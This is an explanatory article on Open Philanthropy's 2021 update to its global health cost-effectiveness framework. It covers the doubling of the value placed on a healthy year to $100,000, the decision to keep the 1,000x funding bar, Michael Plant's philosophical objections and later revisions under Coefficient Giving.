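# Open Philanthropy's 2021 update to its global health funding bar, by Peter Favaloro and Alexander Berger

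## How Open Philanthropy set its funding bar before November 2021

In November 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaking organisation, published *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021), a post on how it compares grants that do different kinds of good, such as preventing malaria and raising incomes. Favaloro and Berger doubled the value the funder places on a year of healthy life relative to extra income. They kept its "bar", the lowest estimated benefit per dollar it considers worth funding, at roughly 1,000x, or a thousand times the good done by giving one dollar to someone with an income of $50,000 a year.

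Open Philanthropy's 1,000x bar dates from 2019, although people often describe the 2021 post as raising the bar to that figure. The post kept the number but changed the units, which made the bar about 20% easier to meet for a typical mix of grants to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Readers could easily get the wrong impression from *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024), an account of the method by one of the funder's managing directors, which gives 2021 as the year the funder published how it settled on a return of 1,000 and does not mention the earlier date. But when Berger announced larger grants the same month as the post, in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021), he described the bar as "continuing to be set" by GiveWell's charities.

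### The organisation and its funders

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. The two set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, and Open Philanthropy says they aim to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. That deadline matters for the bar because spending down a fund means deciding which grants not to make.

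In the same year, GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures to start GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to any kind of giving opportunity. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, GiveWell's chief executive sits on Open Philanthropy's, and much of Open Philanthropy's global health money has gone to charities GiveWell recommends. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

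Alexander Berger had worked on the project since the GiveWell Labs days and became co-chief executive in June 2021, alongside Holden Karnofsky. Peter Favaloro was a research fellow who looked for new causes and helped to set priorities among existing ones. (He now runs the funder's grantmaking on technical AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *Peter Favaloro* staff page.)

### What a bar is for

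Suppose the last million dollars spent on one health programme prevents 200 deaths, and the last million spent on another prevents 100. Moving a million from the second to the first saves 100 more lives at no extra cost. Most programmes have diminishing returns, so each move narrows the gap. The growing programme uses up its best opportunities, and the shrinking one drops its worst. Moving money stops helping once the last dollar does equal good in every programme. Economists call this equalising marginal returns, and the bar is the amount of good the last dollar does at that point.

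Causes with equal marginal returns can have different budgets. Oehlsen compares malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, where the disease killed about 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, with childhood cancer treatment in rich countries, where cancers killed about 7,420. A year of preventive malaria medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child. A funder trying to save as many children as possible would start with malaria. It would fund cancer treatment only when the next dollar for malaria saved no more lives than a dollar for cancer, and no existing charity has enough money to reach that point.

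The same reasoning applies across years, since a dollar not spent now can earn a return and be spent later. In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) describe the ideal procedure, in which the funder lists every grant it could make over the next 50 years, discounts future costs by the expected return on investments, ranks the grants by cost-effectiveness, and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The last grant funded sets the bar. The bar should therefore be lower if the funder has more money and higher if it finds better grants.

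Nobody can draw up such a list, so the bar is an informed guess about where it would end. Staff compare each proposed grant with that guess and save money for a better use later if they find no grant above the bar. Both the bar and the estimates of each grant's value are rough. Open Philanthropy never made its 2019 bar precise, largely because it did not expect its calculations to distinguish an 800x grant from a 1,000x one.

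### A unit for comparing incomes

Open Philanthropy needs a common unit to compare a cash grant in Kenya with a housing campaign in California. It starts from a logarithmic model of income, in which a person's wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of what they earn. A 1% raise then does the same amount of good for anyone. An extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small income than of a large one, so its value is inversely proportional to income. For example, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone on $500 a year as to someone on $50,000.

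Second, Open Philanthropy chose a reference person with an income of $50,000 a year, roughly American GDP per head when it adopted the framework, and defined the value of giving that person one dollar as 1x. A dollar given to someone with a hundredth of that income then counts as 100x.

Larger changes need the full formula, which Oehlsen writes as

v = $50,000 × w × ln(1 + z) × y

where w is the number of people whose incomes rise, z the proportional rise, y the number of years it lasts, and v the value in dollars to the reference person. Raising 100 people's incomes by 1% for a year comes to almost exactly $50,000. This is one log income unit, a total rise of 1 in the natural logarithm of income. Doubling one person's income for a year comes to only about $35,000, since the later dollars of the raise go to somebody who is already better off. Dividing v by the cost of the grant gives its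 multiple.

The model makes contestable assumptions. It applies the same curve to everyone in the world and adds gains across people, which many economists decline to do. In 2019 Open Philanthropy acknowledged credible arguments that a logarithm gives too much weight to extra income for the rich, and others that it gives too little. If an extra dollar lost value more slowly with rising income than a logarithm implies, grants that help Americans would look better compared with grants that help the global poor.

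### A year of healthy life at $50,000

For health, the funder counts disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is roughly one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. A disease's total is the sum of years of life lost to early death and years lived with disability. Saving someone who goes on to live ten more years averts ten DALYs. For disability, each year of illness is multiplied by a severity weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), so preventing ten years of a condition with a weight of 0.2 averts two DALYs.

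The weights come from the Global Burden of Disease, a worldwide statistical project that surveys the public on how bad various conditions are. Chickenpox has a weight of 0.006 and severe malaria 0.113. Critics object that healthy respondents misjudge what illness is like, and that the weights leave out effects on other people, such as grief. Open Philanthropy does not endorse the weights in detail, but uses DALYs because the data cover so many countries and diseases. The weights matter less for its own grants because most of the health benefit comes from preventing deaths. Among children under five in sub-Saharan Africa, years of life lost make up 97% of all DALYs.

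To compare health gains with income gains, Open Philanthropy valued averting one DALY at $50,000, the same as one log income unit, until the 2021 post raised the value of a DALY to $100,000. Under the earlier value, a charity that averted a DALY for $50 produced $50,000 of benefit, or 1,000x its cost.

Open Philanthropy kept no good record of why it had chosen $50,000, so in 2021 Berger gave the reasons as he remembered them. Older work in health economics used similar figures, and the British government's threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of healthy life came to roughly $50,000 in 2007, though that threshold reflects what else the health budget could buy more than what a year of life is worth. Open Philanthropy's grants already heavily favoured health, so a low valuation seemed cautious.

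Berger also remembered that valuing a DALY at $50,000 fitted GiveWell's view that its life-saving charities were about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Cash was at 100x, and at that valuation charities that averted a DALY for about $50 were at 1,000x. He added that the figures no longer matched GiveWell's current ones and that he might be misremembering. If he remembered correctly, Open Philanthropy chose $50,000 partly to reproduce GiveWell's tenfold gap, so the match is not independent support for that value.

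His last reason, which he later called a mistake, was that a value well above GDP per head seemed to imply that more was at stake in people's lives than all the resources in the economy. That seemed wrong to him at the time, but by 2021 he saw no reason in principle why it could not be true. GDP measures what an economy produces in a year, and people may value being alive for that year at far more than their share of the output.

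### From 100x to 1,000x

The first funding bar was based on cash transfers. In 2015, GiveWell and Good Ventures reasoned that a grant was worth making only if it looked better than giving the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash with no conditions to very poor households and could absorb enormous sums. They also set a yearly budget, which Open Philanthropy recalled as 5% of available capital.

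In 2019, Berger explained the arithmetic behind the "100x bar" in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. GiveDirectly's recipients lived on about $290 a year, while the average in the United States was more than $34,000 per person. After overheads of about 10%, the money needed to double one American's income for a year could double the incomes of 106 recipients. The gap is wider, about 170 to 1, when measured against the $50,000 reference income, but overheads and the diminishing value of each further dollar in a large transfer reduce it, and Open Philanthropy kept using 100x as a round number. GiveWell uses different units, in which the same cash transfers are 1x.

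By then cash no longer looked like the right comparison. In 2015 GiveWell had three top charities other than GiveDirectly, which it rated 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash and which could use about $145 million more in the short term. It seemed possible that these opportunities would run out. By the end of 2018 there were seven such charities, rated at roughly 5 to 15 times cash, with room for $290 million, and the best unfilled gaps were about 8 times as cost-effective as cash. If a dollar could always go to one of those gaps, a grant was worth making only if it was more cost-effective than they were. With cash valued at 100x, 5 to 15 times cash was 500x to 1,500x, which Berger rounded to 1,000x.

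He also asked whether such a large advantage over cash was believable. Five published collections of cost-effectiveness estimates, covering health and American social policy, showed a very wide spread, with above-average programmes typically better than the average by a factor of five to ten. Errors in the estimates inflate that spread, but even allowing for them, he thought it would not be very surprising for an excellent programme to be 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash. A claim of 100 times would deserve more suspicion. Unit costs also support a large advantage, since a bednet costs about $5 and a deworming treatment $1 or less, while a cash transfer costs about $250 per person.

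The new bar of 1,000x posed a problem for the funder's other work on helping people alive today. Since 2015 it had made about 300 grants, worth almost $200 million, in scientific research and in four areas of policy: criminal justice, immigration, land use and macroeconomic stabilisation. Berger looked through the largest and found 33, totalling $73 million, for which the responsible staff member had roughly estimated cost-effectiveness before the grant was made. All 33 estimates reached 100x, as expected, since that was the condition for funding. Only eight grants, worth about $32 million, reached 1,000x, and more than half of that money went to a single grant to Target Malaria, which researches genetically modified mosquitoes.

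These estimates were probably too high. Staff made them for grants they already wanted to recommend, and many left out ordinary corrections, such as the chance that the research behind a policy would fail to replicate, while GiveWell built its models far more carefully. However, Berger noted that the average across the 33 grants, weighted by size, was slightly above 1,000x. A funder that expects a few great successes to make up for many failures should care more about that average than about how many grants clear the bar. But the average depends on the few highest guesses, and the exercise gave reasons to distrust them.

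Berger thought research and advocacy might still beat GiveWell's charities, but probably not if they benefited only people in rich countries, where each extra dollar of income counts for little in Open Philanthropy's unit of value. He wanted to look for causes that combined several advantages, such as research on diseases of the poor or advocacy on foreign aid, and he planned no rapid cuts.

Within about three years, the funder had turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation with $50 million of starting funding and was winding down its American macroeconomic grants, Karnofsky and Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. But a new review of its land use grants, which supported building more homes in expensive regions, put their returns well above the bar, subject to an outside check. Work on American policy could therefore still pass.

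### The two portfolios of 2021

Berger's promotion in June 2021 formalised a split that had developed within Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger would run a portfolio now named Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW), which included global health and development, scientific research and farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had called this work "near-termist", but dropped the word because it wrongly suggested indifference to future generations. Karnofsky kept the longtermist portfolio, later renamed Global Catastrophic Risks, which covered risks from advanced AI and pandemics.

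GHW staff judged grants by how much they would improve health or wellbeing, and expected to see recognisable results within about ten years. Longtermist staff judged them by how much they would raise the chance of a long-lasting, good future, though the evidence on this might stay thin for decades. The 1,000x bar applied only to benefits for humans within GHW. For farm animals and the far future, Open Philanthropy relied on worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several sets of values instead of ranking every grant on one scale.

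## How the update revalued a year of healthy life

Open Philanthropy kept its logarithmic model of income but doubled the value of averting a DALY, from one unit of log income to two, or $100,000. At the new rate, a year of healthy life for one person is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1%, or doubling about three people's incomes, for a year. Favaloro and Berger set this rate for poor countries, where most beneficiaries of the funder's life-saving grants live. The funder also began to count fewer lost years for each child who dies, which partly offset the increase.

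### What people would give up to live longer

Economists usually approach the question through the "value of a statistical life". They ask people how much income they would give up for a slightly lower risk of death, or look at how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. Suppose workers accept an additional 1% chance of dying in a given year for an extra $500. A hundred such workers receive an extra $50,000 between them, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $50,000. Dividing that by the years an average worker has left gives the value of one year.

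The best American studies value the life of a working-age adult at about 160 years of income, or 4 years of income for each of the roughly 40 years the adult has left to live. Studies across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, give about 100 years of income, or 2.5 per year of life. These estimates come from trades between small changes in income and small changes in the risk of death. Since 1% of anyone's income is about 0.01 log income units, Favaloro and Berger treat the results as 2.5 to 4 log income units per year of life.

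Few studies cover poorer countries, and their estimates vary widely. The post plots the estimates that the economist Lisa Robinson and colleagues collected for a 2019 review. In one study, rural Bangladeshis valued a year of life at roughly 0.6 years of income. In another, Chinese respondents living on about $840 a year valued it at roughly 7 years of income. All the studies took place in countries that are now middle- or high-income, so even these estimates come from populations somewhat different from the people a malaria charity serves.

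Some economists therefore extrapolate from rich countries. They estimate an income elasticity, e, which is the percentage by which the dollar value of a year of life rises when income rises by 1%. If Americans value a year at 4 times their income, people with a hundredth of American income value it at 4 × 100^(1 − e) times their own income. That multiple is 4 if e is 1, about 2.5 if e is 1.1, and 0.4 if e is 1.5. The post's appendix treats any elasticity from 0.9 to 1.3 as potentially compatible with the data, which puts the multiple between about 6.3 and 1. Since the old value was 1, this method alone gave no reason to abandon it.

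GiveWell had commissioned the research organisation IDinsight to survey the preferences of 1,820 low-income people in Ghana and Kenya in 2018–19. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes the project. The families consumed about $300 per person a year. Their answers implied that saving a child in the family was worth 144 times income per head, and saving an adult 119 times. Dividing those figures by the years each would have left to live gives 2.1 and 3.8 log income units per year of life.

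This is the most direct evidence in the post, but the answers are hard to interpret. Only about 34% of respondents could say that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000. IDinsight went back in 2025 with better comprehension checks and several techniques for getting people to treat hypothetical choices as real. Its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of these made the answers more consistent, and that the Kenyan results were broadly similar to those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents said they would choose saving one more child over giving cash to any number of people. That may be a sincere moral view, but it can't be represented by a finite exchange rate.

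### Life satisfaction and other funders' values

Surveys that ask people to rate their own lives gave a higher figure. In 2013 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers published a chart that put different surveys on a single ladder of life satisfaction. Favaloro and Berger drew a rough trend line through it, from 3.25 for people on $500 a year to 6.5 for people on $32,000. On that line, satisfaction doubles when income rises 64-fold. If a year at double satisfaction is as good as two ordinary years, the 64-fold rise is worth one extra year of life. The natural logarithm of 64 is about 4, so by this method a year of life is worth about 4 log income units.

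The argument depends on two assumptions, that equal steps on the ladder are equal gains in wellbeing and that zero on the ladder is the point where life has no value for the person living it. Favaloro and Berger warned against reading too much into a somewhat arbitrary scale, and added that putting the zero point at 2 would lower the result "a bit", though not nearly enough to justify the old weights. The fall is bigger than "a bit" suggests. On their trend line, one log income unit corresponds to about 0.78 points of satisfaction. Someone at 3.25 is 1.25 points above a zero point of 2, so a year of that life is worth 1.6 log income units. Moving the zero point to about 2.5 gives the old value of 1.

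The post also compares the new weight with other institutions' values. GiveWell's was 1.6. It valued doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1, which makes a unit of log income worth 1.44, and averting a year of disability at 2.3, which is 1.6 times as much. The Lancet Commission on Investing in Health recommended valuing a DALY in poorer countries at 2.3 times GDP per head, and the World Health Organization long treated anything costing less than 3 times GDP per head for each DALY averted as cost-effective. American agencies use about 4 times income, and the British health service's threshold can be as low as 0.7.

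GiveWell's figure depends partly on the survey evidence, so the survey counts twice in the argument, once directly and once through GiveWell. After IDinsight's first survey, GiveWell raised its weight on a child's death from 48 to 100 and on an adult's from 85 to 100 (GiveWell 2025).

### Why the authors stopped at two

Most of these figures are above 2, but Favaloro and Berger's reasons for going no higher have more to do with Open Philanthropy's position than with the evidence. They wanted to stay close to GiveWell because Open Philanthropy made most of its life-saving grants on GiveWell's recommendation, and a stated valuation out of line with those grants would have misdescribed what it was doing. They also trusted GiveWell's deliberations enough to defer to them in part.

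Favaloro and Berger also worried about raising the weight one year and having to lower it the next. A lower value seemed the conservative choice, as the original $50,000 had, and a theoretical argument in the appendix supported a lower value too.

Favaloro and Berger admitted that they disagreed with each other and with colleagues, and that any particular choice "seems fairly arbitrary". They wanted a visibly round number for that reason. The evidence makes a decent case that 1 was too low, but a much weaker one for choosing 2 over 1.6 or 3. The choice of 2 relies heavily on deference to GiveWell, which is not satisfied with its own approach and describes it as a product of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments.

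### How many years a child's death costs

To express a death in DALYs, a funder must decide how many years of life the person lost. The Global Burden of Disease project assumes a life expectancy at birth of about 88 years for everyone, based on the lowest death rates in any large population, so a death before the age of five counts as more than 84 DALYs. With Kenyan life tables, which show how long people there live, a young child's death from malaria counts as 68 DALYs. GiveWell's weights imply 51, because GiveWell counts an adult malaria death as about 32 DALYs and gives a child's death 60% more weight.

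Open Philanthropy had used the Global Burden of Disease figures in much of its own analysis but GiveWell's weights for GiveWell's charities. From 2021 it used GiveWell's weights throughout. Favaloro and Berger argued for a lower number on the grounds that children saved by a marginal grant are probably poorer and sicker than average, so even the national life tables may overstate the years they gain.

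GiveWell did not arrive at its weights that way, however. Its current scale gives 84 units to averting the death of a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. A newborn gets a lower weight than a five-year-old despite having more years ahead, so remaining years cannot explain the difference. GiveWell took the finer age distinctions from a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors. The figure of 51 therefore reflects donors' opinions about how bad it is to die at different ages, as well as any estimate of lifespan.

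At a bar of 1,000x, Open Philanthropy could spend up to $50 per DALY averted under the old value and $100 under the new one. The table shows how much it could spend to avert one child's death under each way of counting.

| Way of counting | DALYs per child death | Allowed cost at $50 per DALY | Allowed cost at $100 per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 51 | $2,550 | $5,100 |
| Kenyan life tables | 68 | $3,400 | $6,800 |
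| Global Burden of Disease | 84 | $4,200 | $8,400 |

Favaloro and Berger use the life tables to represent the old practice. On that basis, the allowed cost rose by half, from $3,400 to $5,100, because the value of each DALY doubled while the number of DALYs fell to 75% of its earlier level. (One footnote gives 67% by mistake; only 75% produces the factor of 1.5 stated there.) For a research grant that staff had assessed with Global Burden of Disease figures, the allowed cost rose only about 21%, from $4,200 to $5,100.

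The change raised the value of averting an adult's death proportionally more than a child's. With an adult malaria death counted as 32 DALYs, the maximum that could be spent to avert one doubled from $1,600 to $3,200. A child's death had counted for a little over twice as much as an adult's under the life tables, and now counted for 1.6 times as much.

Oehlsen reported that by 2024 Open Philanthropy had begun estimating how long the people saved by a grant would live before dying of something else. This tends to lower the estimated benefit of its usual health grants.

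### The rich-country problem

The theoretical argument in the appendix starts from two premises that many people would accept separately: that a higher income makes a person's life better, and that extending a better life does more good than extending a worse one. Together they imply that a year of life is worth more in a rich country than in a poor one.

Under logarithmic utility, someone with 100 times another person's income is ln(100), or about 4.6, log income units better off. If a year of life is worth 2 units in a poor country, it should then be worth 6.6 in a rich one, well above the 2.5 to 4 estimated in studies there. Conversely, if it is worth 4 units in the United States, it should be worth minus 0.6 in the poor country. Favaloro and Berger therefore thought that a high value for poor countries would clash with the evidence from rich ones. But the negative value also suggests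 that the simple model fails somewhere, and nobody at Open Philanthropy proposed acting on it.

Favaloro and Berger called the reasoning deeply concerning and did not resolve it. They pointed out that extending a life costs so much less in poor countries that the difference in cost outweighs any difference in value. For decisions about rich countries, they would test values from 2 to 6 log income units. They calculated that a wrong choice within that range would lose only 2 to 5% of the good the funder could do. The calculation assumes that returns diminish meaningfully as spending grows, and that saving lives in rich countries is at least moderately less cost-effective than the alternatives.

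The funder later took a simpler position, according to Oehlsen. It values life-years equally all over the world, without relying on what local people would pay for them. This is compatible with a logarithmic model of income, which the funder needs only for comparing changes in income. But it requires dropping the premise that the value of saving a life depends on how well off the person is. Someone who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off has a principled reason to drop that premise.

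### Plant's objections

The most thorough criticism came in July 2022 from the philosopher Michael Plant, in the Happier Lives Institute's *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework*. The institute studies how to improve wellbeing cost-effectively, and Plant thinks funders should measure wellbeing directly, by asking people how happy or satisfied they are.

Plant argued that money and health are good for people only because they make their lives go better, so an exchange rate between them needs an account of what a good life consists of. The three main philosophical accounts are based on happiness, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of objective goods such as knowledge and love. Plant could not tell which of these Open Philanthropy accepted, and he thought its evidence relied on rival accounts. Studies of the value of a statistical life record people's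 choices, so in his view they make sense only if satisfying desires is what matters. Even then, most philosophers who hold that view discount ill-informed desires, and many of the Kenyan and Ghanaian respondents had trouble comparing two risks.

Life satisfaction data, by contrast, record how people judge their lives. At a seminar in January 2022, Favaloro used these data to support the logarithmic model, while Berger called life satisfaction "sort of a random subjective question". Plant asked why the funder then relied on it at all.

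The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks only happiness matters can still treat people's choices as evidence of what makes them happy. Berger made a similar point in a written reply, saying that we can learn a lot from noisy measures when they all point the same way. This defence doesn't answer Plant's complaint about misunderstood questions, because confused answers are poor evidence under any theory of what matters.

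His objection about the zero point of the satisfaction scale is more serious. If a life rated 5 out of 10 is neither good nor bad, moving from 4 to 8 turns a bad life into a good one but doesn't double wellbeing. The Kenyans in IDinsight's survey rated their lives at 2.3 on average, so unless the neutral point is close to zero, extending many of the lives that bednets save would count as a harm.

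Berger answered that a neutral point of 5 was "somewhere between unreasonable and unconscionable", and that Open Philanthropy was comfortable holding that saving a life is almost always good. He added that Plant's approach would favour saving lives even more if the neutral point were low. But Plant had argued only that the choice of neutral point matters and that nobody had settled it, not that it should be 5. Berger's position is a reasonable moral commitment, but it does not come from the satisfaction data. Those data can support a value of 4, 1.6 or below zero, depending on a neutral point chosen on other grounds, so they add little to the case for 2.

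Plant compares three theories of how bad death is. Deprivationism measures the badness of death by the wellbeing the person would have had, which makes a child's death worse than an adult's. The time-relative interest account discounts the loss to a young child because the child has only a weak psychological connection to their future self. Epicureans hold that death is not bad for the person who dies. Plant and colleagues roughly calculated that preventing the death of a child under five is worth 154 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year under deprivationism, and 33 times as much under the time-relative account.

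Plant inferred from the figure of 51 DALYs that Open Philanthropy had rejected deprivationism. The post does not reject it outright, since it also gives the practical reason that the children saved may have shorter lives than average. But Plant was right that Open Philanthropy had deferred to GiveWell, and that GiveWell had relied heavily on its donors' views. According to Plant, GiveWell put 60% of the weight on donors' responses, 30% on years of life lost and 10% on earlier staff weights, without explaining why the donors' views were the most plausible.

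Plant's last objection concerned future people. Research by the economist David Roodman for GiveWell suggested that when aid prevents two child deaths, parents have about one fewer child. Someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible should then roughly halve the value of saving a life, while someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway can ignore the missing birth. Favaloro and Berger had said they had no settled view on this. Plant replied that leaving births out of the calculation already favors one view. Berger objected that Roodman counted only one generation, and that the extra surviving child will probably have children too, which could more than reverse the adjustment within a few decades. His objection answers the claim about the direction of the adjustment, but it also implies that the choice of theory could matter a great deal.

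Plant and Berger disagreed most about whether these questions were worth resolving. Plant wanted Open Philanthropy to divide its human-focused money among several sets of assumptions, perhaps four to begin with. He argued that this would change grants, because his institute had found psychotherapy for depression about nine times as cost-effective as cash transfers in low-income countries. Berger said that Open Philanthropy cared less about consistency than philosophers do and wanted to know how a criticism would change its spending. He thought that accepting Plant's points would mean more money for saving children and for farm animals, not for mental health. GiveWell gave Berger's view some support in 2023, when it used life satisfaction to compare the psychotherapy charity StrongMinds with one of its own life-saving programmes and concluded that StrongMinds was less cost-effective than its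 top charities.

Berger also cited the calculation that using a wrong weight reduces the good done by only 2 to 5%. Plant suspected that this held only within a narrow range of moral views, and the post supports his suspicion. The calculation concerned errors between 2 and 6 log income units in rich countries, so it cannot show that the neutral point or the badness of death for a small child makes little difference.

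### The $100,000 value in 2026

Favaloro and Berger expected to revisit the figure and said they could imagine major changes, but it is unchanged five years later. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, the funder's current explanation of its method, values a healthy year at around $100,000 in the funder's units. It describes this as the middle of a range from six months to ten years of income, or $25,000 to $500,000 at the $50,000 reference income. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* equated a 1,000x return with a year of healthy life for $100, which implies the same value.

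Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) still puts the funder's weight on health, relative to income, 25% above GiveWell's, a ratio of 2 to 1.6. GiveWell has said it may revise its weights, possibly by drawing on the growing number of studies of the value of a statistical life in poorer countries, which it had not reviewed as of 2025.

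## Why the bar stayed at 1,000x and what that meant for GiveWell's charities

Doubling the value of a healthy year raised the scores of health grants without making any of them do more good. Open Philanthropy would have had to raise its bar to about 1,300x to keep funding exactly the same grants. It kept the bar at 1,000x because it expected to have much more money to give away than it had in 2019.

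### What the new weights did to a typical grant

Favaloro and Berger illustrate the change with a vitamin A programme that the charity Helen Keller International runs in Kenya. GiveWell estimated that $100,000 given to the programme prevented about 14 child deaths and raised incomes by a total of 500 log income units. Under the old weights, the deaths counted for 14 × 68 × $50,000, or $47.6 million, and the income gains for 500 × $50,000, or $25 million. Together that is about 730 times the cost. Under the new weights, the deaths counted for 14 × 51 × $100,000, or $71.4 million, and the income gains still counted for $25 million, which comes to about 960 times the cost. (Their own results, 747x and 977x, are slightly higher, presumably because they used unrounded inputs.)

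The size of the jump depended on what a charity did. A grant that only raised incomes scored the same as before. One that only prevented child deaths scored 1.5 times as much, and one that only prevented adult deaths scored twice as much. Open Philanthropy estimated that, at the old weights, a typical dollar to GiveWell's top charities produced 55% of its value by raising incomes, 41% by preventing child deaths and 4% by preventing adult deaths. The new weights therefore multiplied its value by

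55% × 1 + 41% × 1.5 + 4% × 2 ≈ 1.25

A grant with this mix could now reach 1,000x with 1/1.25, or 80%, of the cost-effectiveness it had needed before, which is the 20% fall in the bar. But a charity that only raised incomes still had to produce one log income unit for every $50. Income gains made up so much of the mix because about 30% of the money went to deworming, whose benefits in GiveWell's models came entirely from higher incomes.

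For some years, the least cost-effective grants GiveWell funded had been about 10 times as good as cash, or roughly 1,000x in the old units and 1,300x in the new ones. Keeping the bar at 1,000x in the new units therefore meant choosing to fund grants that would previously have fallen short.

### Why more money meant a lower bar

By late 2021, Open Philanthropy expected all donors together to give about twice as much to GiveWell's recommendations in the future as it had expected in 2019. It assumed that the good done by the last dollar is proportional to S^−0.375, where S is the amount of funding, so doubling the funding reduces that good by about 23% (2^−0.375 ≈ 0.77).

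Both inputs were rough, because Open Philanthropy had no precise forecast from 2019 to compare with and fitted the exponent (eta, in economists' notation) to projections that GiveWell considered quite uncertain. If expected funding had grown by half instead of doubling, the value of the last dollar would have fallen by only 14% on the same curve. With an eta of 1, which Favaloro and Berger thought more accurate for research and advocacy, doubling the money would halve that value.

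Favaloro and Berger had one check on the curve. In 2020 GiveWell found about $210 million of grants at least 10 times as good as cash, from which the curve predicts about $380 million at 8 times or better. GiveWell expected to find $400 million at that level in 2021, although it had only recently begun to look for grants below 10 times. This was slightly more than the curve predicted, which was a reason to set the bar slightly higher.

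Most of the other changes implied a lower bar. Open Philanthropy had modelled how fast to spend its money over about 50 years. For charities like GiveWell's, the model's results supported spending about 9% of the relevant assets each year, much faster than before. Investment returns may not make up for waiting, because the best opportunities become scarcer as poverty and child mortality decline, and a fund with a deadline must later spend whatever it has saved at a faster rate. The results also suggested that the bar should fall by about 4% a year, which would have taken it from 1,000x in 2021 to about 815x in 2026.

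The assets themselves had grown with the stock market. Favaloro and Berger also expected other people to give more, including new billionaires interested in effective altruism and donors who had made money from cryptocurrency. They noted that this overlaps with the doubling of GiveWell's expected funding, so readers can't simply add the effects together. They had not published the model behind the faster spending, so readers can easily reproduce the 23% but must largely trust them on the overall fall of about 20%.

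### Could research and advocacy have set a higher bar?

If Open Philanthropy could have spent billions of dollars a year on research or advocacy that did more good than GiveWell's last grant, that work should have set the bar, and GiveWell's charities should have received nothing. Open Philanthropy thought some research or advocacy was that good. The Gates Foundation, for example, spent more than half a billion dollars a year on global health research, and Open Philanthropy thought the last dollar of that spending plausibly did more good than GiveWell's last dollar. But it had found nothing that was clearly better and could also absorb billions.

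Open Philanthropy gave a rough argument for expecting limits on how much funding far more cost-effective programmes could absorb. About 5 million children under five die each year. At a bar of 8 times cash, preventing one of these deaths costs $4,000 to $7,000, depending on how one counts the other benefits, so preventing all of them at that price would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year. A programme ten times as cost-effective that could absorb more than $3 billion a year would have to do as much good as preventing all of these deaths.

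This is a good reason to doubt a tenfold advantage at that scale, but it does little to rule out a twofold advantage, which would have been enough to push GiveWell's charities below the bar. By 2023, Berger and Oehlsen's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* gave the discovery of better grants in newer programmes as one reason for a much higher bar.

Favaloro and Berger said they were not very confident that the bar, or the estimates they compared with it, were correct even to within a factor of 2. A true figure of 500x or 2,000x would not have surprised them much. The 20% fall is small compared with that uncertainty. But many of the possible errors affect both the old and new bars, so the direction of the change is better supported than the bar's level.

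### Translating GiveWell's multiples

The figure of 1,000x came from a forecast that GiveWell's last grant would end up 7 to 8 times as good as cash. Cash transfers, which Open Philanthropy usually rounded to 100x, came to 119x in a fuller calculation. Because the funder put 25% more weight on health than GiveWell did, and health made up about half of the benefits at GiveWell's own weights, it raised GiveWell's scores by a factor of 50% × 1.25 + 50%, or 1.125. The middle of the forecast then gives

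7.5 × 1.125 × 119 ≈ 1,000

and the whole range gives roughly 900x to 1,100x.

This conversion assumes that GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's estimates are comparable, which Favaloro and Berger doubted. GiveWell was more careful, but it also counted some secondary benefits that Open Philanthropy left out, such as the higher incomes that follow from better health. Favaloro and Berger suspected that Open Philanthropy's rough estimates should be held to a somewhat higher bar, but did not know how much higher.

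In 2022 researchers at the two organisations tested this by assessing samples of each other's grants. Open Philanthropy's estimates were about 1.1 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, and 1.27 times as high for Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy settled on an adjustment factor of 1.18 in GiveWell's favour. Coefficient Giving reported that when the researchers repeated the exercise with new grants in 2025, the ratio was 1.11 for GiveWell's grants but about 3 for its own.

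Under Coefficient Giving's methods, a GiveWell grant is therefore as good as an in-house grant that scores 1.11 times as high. Under GiveWell's methods, the figure is 3, because GiveWell would cut the in-house score to a third. Coefficient Giving gave the two views equal weight and raised the factor to 1.6, which is about the harmonic mean of 1.11 and 3. It also learned that health made up about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, rather than 50%, which raises the factor of 1.125 to about 1.19. Together these changes raised its estimate of the value of GiveWell's grants by 44%. GiveWell listed the reassessment among the reasons its largest funder renewed its support in December 2025.

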